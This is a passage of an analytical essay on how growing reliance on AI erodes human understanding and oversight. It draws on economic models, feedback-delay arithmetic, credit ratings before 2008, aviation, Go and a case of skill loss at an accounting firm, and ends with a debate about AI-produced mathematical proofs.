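Liability makes a firm bear the losses it causes. Each of the five hospitals already bears 20% of the damage from its own decision, so a liability rule that raised this share above 30% would be enough to make them keep the reviews.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the incentive in their model. The tax must equal the loss to other firms, which would be $8 million for each of the five hospitals. A basic income or a tax on profits may help displaced workers, but it doesn't change how much firms automate. But a tax on automation would be a crude way to protect understanding, because a hospital can automate a task and still employ people who understand it.

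Liability for harm is better targeted, but courts have to trace the harm to its cause. If a physician misses a tumor, the patient can hardly prove that the hospital's decision to stop case reviews ten years earlier was to blame. With AI agents, it may even be hard to tell which agent did the damage and who is responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing legal entities called A-corps, which could accumulate resources until AI systems controlled much of the economy. The paper relies on taxes and voters to deal with that.

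Liability can also encourage physicians to rely too much on AI. If courts treated any departure from an AI system's advice as negligence, physicians would follow that advice even when they knew it was wrong.

An insurer can turn a distant loss into a yearly cost for a hospital. If hospitals without reviews paid $2 million more in premiums, each of the five hospitals would again lose more than it saved by dropping reviews. But the insurer would need to know how much reviews reduce the risk, which is hard to estimate for failures that are rare or have never happened.

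Insurance also works badly when everyone depends on the same system. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If all the hospitals use one AI system that fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays $10 billion in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. The average annual payout is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. There is little direct evidence yet on whether liability or insurance has led firms to keep more human review of AI.

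### Common standards

A rule that requires all five hospitals to keep their reviews leaves each $7 million better off than if they had all dropped them, so the hospitals should welcome it if they trust their rivals to obey. A government rule has an advantage over a private agreement because the government can demand records that competitors never see. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make this point about their tax, and warn that a tax in only one country could drive automation abroad. That danger is smaller for hospitals than for software companies.

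Rival states have no government above them, but they may still share an interest in human control of weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of theirs. A country could want this even if it didn't trust the other side's officers, as long as it considered fully autonomous weapons more dangerous. Checking compliance would be difficult because inspectors can more easily confirm that an officer has to press a button than tell whether the officer understands what the system recommends.

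A hospital rule has the same problem, because physicians can complete the required review hours without learning anything. Audits like those Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI laboratories would test understanding more directly. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to keep regulating AI differently. If they do, researchers could compare how well physicians perform without AI under each set of rules.

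## How quickly failures become visible

Failures slow the loop by leading physicians to check the AI system's proposals again, but only once people can see the failures. Until then, the hospital keeps handing over decisions. The time between a mistake and the point when people can see it is the feedback delay, which Catalini and colleagues count as part of the cost of checking.

If reliance doubles every 8 months and a flaw shows after 24, reliance doubles three times before anyone reacts. Exposure, meaning the number of decisions at risk each month, is then eight times larger at discovery than when the flaw arose. In general, it grows by a factor of

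2^(feedback delay / doubling time)

A system that made 1,000 decisions a month at the start would make about 81,000 flawed or suspect decisions before the failure was discovered, compared with 24,000 if reliance stayed constant. Discovering the failure within 12 months would reduce the total to about 21,000. The physicians also lose practice during the delay, so fewer of them can fix the failures they find.

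Old information also makes it harder to correct by the right amount. Suppose managers adjust reliance each month by 10% of the gap between its current level and the one they want. If their figures are six months old, they overshoot a little and then settle. If the figures are 24 months old, they keep cutting long after reliance has fallen to the level they want, then overcorrect in the other direction, and the swings keep growing. With figures that old, they can correct only about 6% of the gap each month without causing growing swings.

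### Why some failures stay hidden

Programmers often learn of an error quickly because the program stops working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts this with law, where a qualified person has to judge the work, and with long-range planning, where early errors compound and there is no correct answer to check against. Naito describes a case in which a lawyer cited rulings that did not exist. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the citations in an order that an appeals court later threw out.

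Software can also fail while producing plausible output. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) examines one AI agent system in daily use, where such failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. People looking at the output caught about 70% of them, and automatic tests caught almost none. The failures that lasted longest arose between components that each worked correctly.

Some failures are small but frequent, and are easy to find if somebody counts them. Naito cites research in which AI summaries of clinical notes contained invented information in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A physician who reads 20 summaries a day would see invented information every three or four days, and might think little of it. A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a month would have about 147 with invented information and 345 with omissions.

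Counting failures doesn't help much when they are rare and large. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance of twenty years without one. At 3% a year, that chance is still 54%. Twenty years without a disaster is therefore weak evidence about whether the risk has tripled.

Slow, diffuse harm never produces a single case that looks like a mistake. If a discharge policy slightly raises patients' risk of heart failure five years later, the hospital can discover this only by comparing its patients with similar patients under another policy. That comparison becomes impossible if every hospital has adopted the same system.

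Other failures never appear on the chosen metric. If patients who die at home don't count as readmitted, their deaths won't show up even in another ten years of readmission data, and someone has to look at something other than readmissions to find them.

### Falling estimates and rising risk

People often judge a system's safety by how long it has run without a crisis. Shuchen Meng's model in *Cognitive Debt* shows how this can mislead them. After each period, people revise their estimate of the chance of a crisis as follows:

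new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (1 after a crisis, 0 otherwise)

The learning rate, λ, is the weight people give to the latest period. If λ is 0.1, an estimate of 5% falls to about 0.6% after 20 quiet periods. As the estimate falls, people rely more on AI.

The true risk depends on what Meng calls cognitive leverage. This is people's cognitive debt (roughly, the AI-assisted work they couldn't check or redo themselves) divided by their unaided ability. With L for leverage, M for how concentrated the AI market is, and constants c and n, where n is at least 1, the chance of a crisis is

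1 − exp(−c × M × Lⁿ)

In Meng's simulation, each period debt grows by 10% on its own and ability fades by 4%. If people took on no new debt and did not practice, leverage would grow about 15-fold in 20 periods. With n = 1, a true risk of 1% would then rise to about 14%, while people's estimate of it would fall to 0.6%. Meng names this divergence after Hyman Minsky, an economist who argued that long periods of calm encourage risky borrowing.

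A crisis would raise the estimate from 0.6% to about 10.5%, but seven quiet periods would bring it back to 5%.

Meng acknowledges that a quiet period wouldn't mislead a fully informed observer, who would know that risk depends on leverage and could conclude that risk was rising. The people in the model see only whether a crisis occurs, and they estimate risk from past crises even though their own behavior is changing that risk. A hospital could avoid some of this error by testing its physicians without AI each year. Meng's proof that leverage rises throughout a quiet period also leaves out deliberate practice, which people in the model can use to reduce their debt. The model shows that calm can be misleading, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

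### Patching AI failures with more AI

Even a visible failure may not reduce reliance. In Meng's model, a person's output is her unaided ability multiplied by a factor that rises with AI use. Suppose a physician has to handle 100 cases a week and could handle 50 alone, so AI has to double her output. If she can handle only 40 alone by the time the system fails, AI has to multiply her output by 2.5. She may respond to the failure by using more AI, which lets her ability decline further. Meng calls this a false-correction loop.

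The result requires that her quota stays in force, that her ability has already fallen, and that she values meeting the quota now more than recovering her skill. Any practice she does after the failure must also be too little to offset the new debt. Finally, AI must be able to raise her output right after failing, which is plausible after a brief outage but less so after a deep flaw is discovered.

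Meng's proof also leaves out how the failure affects people's estimate of risk. In the rest of the model, a higher estimate makes them use less AI, which would counteract the patching. The hospital could weaken the loop more directly by closing some beds after a failure to give physicians time to work without the system.

### A supervisor who never finds out

People who supervise an AI system may never learn whether it is better than they are, as de Véricourt and Gurkan showed in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023). In their model, a physician supervises a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she orders the biopsy. She does what seems best for each patient, so she never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

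Suppose she knows that the machine is one of two types. A good one flags 90% of patients with tumors and 10% of healthy patients, and a poor one flags 70% and 20%. Her own skill lies in between. As long as she follows the machine, she gets results only for patients it flags. Each tumor she finds multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and each false alarm halves them.

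If 10 of every 100 patients have tumors, a good machine flags nine of them, along with nine healthy patients. Seeing those results would cut her odds that the machine is good to about a fiftieth of what they were, so she begins to overrule it. She then also biopsies patients whom the machine cleared but she finds suspicious, and learns that it was usually right. Her trust recovers and she follows the machine again, but then its false alarms start to lower her trust. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever.

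When tumors are common, she can make the opposite mistake and end up permanently trusting a poor machine. If 60 of every 100 patients have a tumor, a poor machine flags 42 of them and only eight healthy patients. Most of its flags are correct, and she never sees the 18 tumors it missed. With these numbers, the paper's formulas imply that a good machine's supervisor never settles if fewer than about 23% of patients have tumors, and that a poor machine's supervisor may settle on the wrong answer if more than about 44% do.

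Both mistakes arise because she learns nothing from patients she doesn't follow up. In reality, a missed tumor eventually causes symptoms, so she may find out after several years rather than never. Follow-up scans of a random sample of the patients the machine cleared would shorten that wait.

### When a failure teaches

The 2.7-fold gain in skill that Park and colleagues found in their simulation came from AI outages, a kind of failure that everyone notices immediately. An outage stops everyone from delegating to AI for one time step, so everyone practices. With AI at 90% of expert ability, average skill ended at 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 without outages, 0.16 with outages in 5% of time steps, 0.28 with outages in 20%, and still only 0.35 with outages in 25%.

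The simulation does not count the harm that outages cause. The practice rule described earlier, which made people do 20% of tasks without AI, preserved about as much skill as outages in 20% of time steps. The hospital could schedule this practice for a quiet afternoon instead of waiting for the system to fail during an emergency.

Silent errors don't have this effect. If the system recommends the wrong drug and nobody notices, no physician takes over and gets practice. The workers in Singh and colleagues' model learn partly by taking over from a failed AI, so they too would have to know that it had failed.

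A noticed failure can also come too late to teach people cheaply. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization whose staff and automatic checker look for errors together. The organization bears the full cost of any errors they miss, and it decides how much to spend on keeping its staff skilled. The model gives the following detection rates after a long period without outages:

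| | Checker working | Start of an outage | After ten periods of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative checker | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| More informative checker | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the better checker, the organization stops routine practice because human skill adds little while the checker works. During an outage, the organization starts rebuilding that skill, but most errors get through at first. This can still be a sensible choice. Over the long run, the organization misses 8.8% of errors with the better checker and 15.0% with the other, although during outages it misses 41.3% with the better checker and 23.0% with the other.

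Retraining that starts after a failure doesn't protect anyone until it takes effect. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need about 37% more skill than the minimum when the outage begins. An organization that can safely postpone decisions needs less extra skill.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on credit ratings, a proxy whose failure took years to show. Banks bundled mortgages into securities, and agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated those securities. Many investors used the ratings in place of their own judgment of the mortgages. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

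Rules that required some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets increased the demand for high ratings. The sellers of the securities paid for the ratings, so a strict agency risked losing business. The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

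For a while, rising house prices hid bad loans, because borrowers who couldn't pay could often sell or refinance. But the rating agencies suspected as early as 2004 that fraud, lax lending and unsustainable prices were undermining their models, according to American Banker's report on a Senate investigation. Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had revised their models by then, but they did not apply the new versions to thousands of existing securities until mid-2007.

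On July 10, 2007, the two agencies announced downgrades of more than $17 billion of mortgage bonds. Stocks and the dollar fell the same day, as The Washington Times (2007) reported. Moody's downgraded slices of such securities and similar products 36,346 times in 2007 and 2008, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009). Nearly a third of those slices had been rated AAA, the highest grade.

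About three years passed between the first suspicions and the mass downgrades. For much of that time, people inside the agencies could see the problem, so earlier detection alone would not have been enough. The correction then came all at once. The US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) found that the July downgrades made the value of mortgage securities plummet and led their market to collapse. Earlier downgrades would probably have caused smaller losses, because investors would have bought fewer of these securities.

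The case is weaker evidence that reliance on a proxy destroys understanding. The agencies' analysts still understood mortgages well enough to worry about them, and the conflict of interest explains much of the delay. The crisis did not remove that conflict. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the 2010 reform law had done little to change who pays for ratings. The Senate panel suggested that the US securities regulator rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would at least make a failing proxy easier to spot.

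### Finding failures sooner

An organization can plant errors to measure how well its reviewers catch them, without waiting for real harm. Planted errors can also keep reviewers motivated. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the planted errors may differ from those in real papers. AI monitors at leading companies have faced similar tests, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who back them up.

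False alarms matter because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan therefore use a standard measure of how well someone can tell good work from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good work rejected)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and rejects 5% of good work has a d′ of 1.645. If she becomes more suspicious and rejects 20% of good work, she catches 79% of errors, but her d′ and her skill are unchanged. The extra caution could still be useful during an outage. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to show that she is far below the 2.93 needed to catch 90% of errors while rejecting 5% of good work, but not to detect a small decline from one test to the next.

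Random audits can find problems that nobody thought to test for with planted errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies examine random samples of AI output and report the share with defects and how long the defects took to discover. If a flaw affects 2% of the hospital's decisions and auditors recognize 80% of bad cases, ten audits a month will find the first bad case after about six months on average. With reliance doubling every 8 months, exposure will have grown about 1.7-fold by then, instead of eightfold after 24 months. Fifty audits a month would cut the wait to five or six weeks.

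The auditors may need several bad cases to recognize a pattern, and some harm shows only if they follow patients after discharge. Random audits are close to useless for rare failures. If a flaw affects one decision in 10,000, ten audits a month would take about a century to find it. In the agent system that *Mechanizing the User's Eye* examines, checks based on past failures blocked 87% of repeat failures but prevented no new kinds.

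Unaided drills show whether people can take over when a system fails. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active license. Anyone who misses that minimum must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also practice specified emergencies and take an operating test every year.

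Some evidence suggests that such practice works. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did, but pilots who had flown more recently may have differed in other ways. Regulators also have to know whether the practice takes place. The US aviation regulator encouraged manual flying in 2013, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually.

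Hospitals can detect rare failures sooner by pooling incident reports. If a failure has a 1% chance of happening at any one hospital each year, a single hospital would see it about once a century on average, but a group of 500 would see about five cases a year. Reports of near misses would provide more warning. But staff can report only what they notice, so an error that looks plausible may never be reported. The number of reports is also a poor target, because rewarding wards for having few incidents may reduce reporting without reducing failures.

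## Divisions of labor that have held and one that failed

Most patients have never been able to check their physicians' diagnoses, and physicians rely on drug trials they didn't run and scanners they couldn't build. Medicine works anyway, so widespread ignorance doesn't by itself make a division of labor unstable. People have also handed skilled work to machines many times, usually without serious trouble.

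### Knowledge held on trust

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people hold many of their beliefs on trust. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but did not have the evidence himself. In his view, a layperson who has good reason to think an expert has done the necessary research also has good reason to accept the expert's conclusion, even if she could never follow the research. If she insisted on working everything out for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

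Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, and one group then spent about 60 analyzing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that their results might require. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no single member does.

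But a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and it helps if several people have it. Hardwig points out that a layperson has to worry about whether an expert is biased or lying, while other experts can test the argument itself. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that thinking for oneself is the right ideal for experts, even if it isn't for everyone. If all the experts deferred to one colleague, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than that colleague's opinion.

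In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agrees that experts depend on each other but rejects Hardwig's claim that laypeople have no evidence of their own. If a long record of correct answers counts as evidence, people could have good reason to trust a machine that nobody understands. They would still need a way to notice when the record stopped being a good guide.

### Calculators and compilers

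Calculators took over arithmetic, but students who used them generally kept the ability to do it by hand. Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, combined 79 studies and found that average students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold them back. Ellington (2003) reached a similar conclusion from 54 studies. Students' skills improved when both lessons and tests allowed calculators. When tests didn't allow them, the results were mixed, but calculators did no harm. Both reviews cover schoolchildren, so they provide little evidence about adults who haven't done arithmetic by hand for decades.

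Anyone who knows some arithmetic can check a calculator's answer in seconds. The product of 38 and 52 should be close to 40 × 50, or 2,000, so a student who gets 19,760 knows she pressed a wrong key. She also has to decide what to multiply. The Turkish students who used a plain GPT-4 chat could hand over that decision too, which may be why they learned less.

The order of learning may also matter. In Krakauer's model, people who get the tool first stay dependent on it, so he recommends teaching arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents. The fourth-grade result is consistent with this, but one exception in a large review is weak evidence for a critical period.

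Compilers took over a much larger share of a profession's work. A compiler translates human-readable code into the instructions a processor carries out. Before IBM released its Fortran compiler in 1957, many programmers wrote those instructions by hand, and some doubted that a machine could do it as efficiently. Most programmers today have never needed to learn to write them. A small number of specialists maintain the compilers, and many are paid by companies whose products depend on them.

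This arrangement has held even though compilers make mistakes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong instructions without any warning. They could catch these errors without understanding the compilers, because a correct program of the kind they generated should give the same result whichever compiler translates it. The method works well when separate teams write the compilers and rarely make the same mistake, but the tests of AI judges showed that AI systems' errors overlap more than that.

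A programmer who uses a compiler still writes and reads the program itself, in a language with precise rules, and the compiler has to preserve its meaning. Some people compare AI coding agents to compilers, but a request in English leaves many decisions open. If an agent makes those decisions and nobody reads the code, the programmer has given up writing and reading the program as well as translating it into machine code.

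### Pilots and Go players

Airline pilots must be able to take over when automation fails, so airlines cannot leave that skill to a few specialists. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had much more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments.

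An examiner who watched only how smoothly the pilots flew would have missed the more serious loss, which was in their mental skills. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The experiment was small, but it gives reason to be wary of treating one unaided skill as a measure of understanding.

Aviation has strong incentives to correct such problems. Crashes are visible at once, independent investigators publish what they find, and pilots' own lives are at risk. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots stalled the plane and failed to recover, and all 228 people on board died. After that crash and another stall accident near Buffalo the same year, US regulators adopted a rule in 2013 requiring airlines to train pilots to recover from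 full stalls and to fly by hand when airspeed readings are unreliable, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

Even though nobody could overlook the failures, some of the training became mandatory only ten years later. Flying remained very safe in the meantime, partly because the automation is good and partly because pilots already had to train regularly. Simulators also let them practice handling disasters without risking anyone's life. The division of labor in aviation is stable because regulators and airlines keep spending money on it.

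Professional Go players have become better since machines overtook them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years. Because a program did the rating, players who just memorized the openings it rates highly would score higher too.

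An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that players began to improve when they could see how programs evaluated different moves. Seeing only which moves AlphaGo chose had not been enough. Players also had a reason to study those evaluations, because tournaments ban AI during play and they had to play their next match without it. Fans still pay to watch people play. A hospital that wanted only good decisions would have no such reason to keep people making them.

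The players' knowledge was also useful for checking the machines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found a way of surrounding KataGo's stones that KataGo did not evaluate as dangerous. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo. Years of superhuman results had not revealed the flaw. It took another program to find it, but people who understood Go could see what was going wrong and exploit the flaw themselves.

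### An accounting firm that lost a skill

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the arrangement failed at a Northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees, some of whom do the accounting for other companies. Part of their job is to record how buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. The law allows a company to use different figures for this in its own accounts and in its tax return. If the accounts write off €10,000 of a machine's value each year and the tax return writes off €25,000, the machine's two recorded values differ by €45,000 after three years. Somebody has to track that difference for every asset.

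The accountants found this work tedious, and in 2008 the firm bought a program that did it and produced a finished tax report. They said the program made no mistakes. The tax office had often queried the firm's reports but now seldom did. When it did, one accountant pasted in the program's answer.

The accountants were legally responsible for the reports, but they gradually stopped checking them, following what the program did, and keeping up with tax law. The program could display the logic behind its calculations, but they rarely looked. Two of them had joined at about the time the firm introduced the program and never learned to handle the difficult cases.

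Managers had seen some of the danger and appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others. But the work was going well, so they didn't require the other accountants to attend and never tested their skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues identify two reinforcing loops. In one, the accountants relied on the program and paid less attention, which weakened their skills. In the other, the firm saw better performance and enforced less training.

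In 2015, after seven years by this account, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. (*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same case, gives the period as more than a decade.) The accountants had a chance to say what the new system should do but no longer knew everything the old one had done. One function the firm left out as a "luxury feature" allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax returns.

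The accountant who attended the training left soon afterward. Months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences because nobody had realized that doing so was part of the job. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's maker to trace the missing amounts, and a client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again.

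The accountants wanted the automation back, but managers insisted that they learn the work, and this time the firm made training compulsory. The accountants studied tax rules, compared old reports with new calculations to work out the program's logic, and wrote manuals for each other. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then began to automate some repetitive steps again, but expected the team to keep the knowledge.

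Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on interviews, mostly after the fact, and only four of their interviewees had lost skill themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before or after. Still, this is one of the few cases where researchers could follow the loss and recovery of a skill in a real workplace.

Until 2015, clients received correct reports, and Hardwig's chain of trust ended with people at the software company who knew the tax rules. The managers broke that chain without knowing it was there when they removed the program. Removing a program that worked was arguably a mistake, but the arrangement wasn't very stable to begin with, because it worked only as long as nobody changed anything. Firms change software all the time, and vendors raise prices or go out of business.

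The recovery doesn't show whether a tipping point exists, because the firm removed the tool completely, and in most of the models discussed earlier, skill returns when that happens. A better test would be whether the accountants kept their skill once part of the automation came back, but the papers don't cover that.

The firm could also ask the program's makers, who had written its rules and could explain them. The developers of a large AI model may not know why it treated a particular asset as it did, so a firm in the same position that relied on such a model could find that nobody was able to explain the result.

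### Proofs that computers can check

Unlike accountants, mathematicians in late 2026 can confirm that an answer is right without trusting whoever produced it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. The proof has to be in a formal language, but it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A human referee may need months to check a long proof, while a computer can often check the formal version in minutes or hours.

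Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean's basic whole numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) is always 0, and a reader who expects −1 will misunderstand what was proved. But a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so a few careful people can check many statements.

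Yet many leading mathematicians are unhappy. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reported that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier. The signatories accept that AI can solve such problems, but they object that a solution is only a proxy for understanding.

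Solved problems used to be a good proxy for understanding. A mathematician who solved a famous problem almost always had a new idea, and others then spent years discussing and simplifying it until it was fit for a textbook. Teachers also gave students problems to develop their skills, not because anyone needed the answers. According to the declaration, AI companies now announce solutions too quickly for anyone to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. The medalists warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions that new ideas need to develop.

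The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls for action on the challenges that AI poses for mathematical research. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days, and the International Mathematical Union had already endorsed it in June.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects that mathematicians have always built on theorems they hadn't fully digested. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks that formally verified AI proofs just add to what mathematicians can use, and that interpreting them may take a whole community.

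This is Hardwig's point again, a good defense of using results one doesn't understand. But specialists wrote the classification, and each part had people who understood it. Some of them have since spent decades on a more orderly version that younger mathematicians can learn from. A new AI proof may have nobody who understands any part of it until someone does that work.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, raises the other objection. He agrees that understanding matters more than results but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish. He writes that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medalists wasted a chance to call for different rewards.

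People may still be able to catch up with an AI's ideas. If an AI system proved a new theorem, for example, researchers could come to understand it by working through the proof, simplifying it and explaining it to others. This is much of the work the medalists fear nobody will do. But it takes time. If mathematicians could work through 500 such proofs a year and AI produced 2,000, after ten years there would be 15,000 correct results that nobody could explain.

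### Whether cheap checking is enough

Mathematics wouldn't become less reliable if unexplained proofs accumulated. Physicians who lose understanding get worse at noticing a bad score, but a proof checker works just as well if every mathematician forgets how the proof goes, so the loss of understanding doesn't make errors harder to catch. As long as a few people understand the checker and can read the statements, easy checking keeps the results correct.

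Checking proofs by computer does not keep people's understanding from declining, and may even speed up the decline. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the 25 signatories, asked for a computer check of one of his difficult proofs. Volunteers translated the central part into Lean by hand over about six months. Scholze wrote afterward that he hadn't really understood why his argument worked until he saw their work. If AI had done the translation overnight, he would have been just as certain that the proof was correct, but he might not have learned why it worked.

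This would not immediately harm anyone outside mathematics. An AI company that solves a famous problem gets the publicity, while students lose the chance to learn from working on it and mathematicians later lack ideas they need. Like the physician who never writes up her case, the company bears little of the loss its choice causes.

Most work also has no equivalent of a formal proof. Accountants can check that two columns match, but deciding whether a report complies with tax law takes judgment. The hospital can't write down everything patients need in a form a computer could check, and trying to do so would only produce another proxy.

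The older cases may also be a poor guide to AI for the more basic reason that they left part of the work to people. People with calculators still chose the calculation, programmers with compilers still wrote the program, and pilots with autopilot still had to take over in an emergency. AI systems can increasingly choose the problem, do the work, write the test and judge the result. If they do all of this, nobody may get the practice that kept earlier arrangements working. Gaube and colleagues note that people overseeing an AI system can step in only if they understand enough to recognize when they should.

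But unlike a calculator, which can't explain long division, an AI system can explain a proof, answer a student's questions and set her exercises. Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without getting better at the rest of mathematics. If it gets better at explaining, the time between a proof and a textbook could shrink from decades to weeks. The Go players' improvement suggests that even experts can learn from a system that has overtaken them.

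But the accountants had a program that could explain itself, and they ignored the explanations for years because they never had to work without the program. Explanations can also be wrong, or clear enough that readers think they have understood when they haven't. A mathematician can check whether she has understood by putting the explanation away and trying to prove a related theorem. Go players face a similar test at every tournament and pilots face one in the simulator, but the accountants didn't face one until the program was gone.
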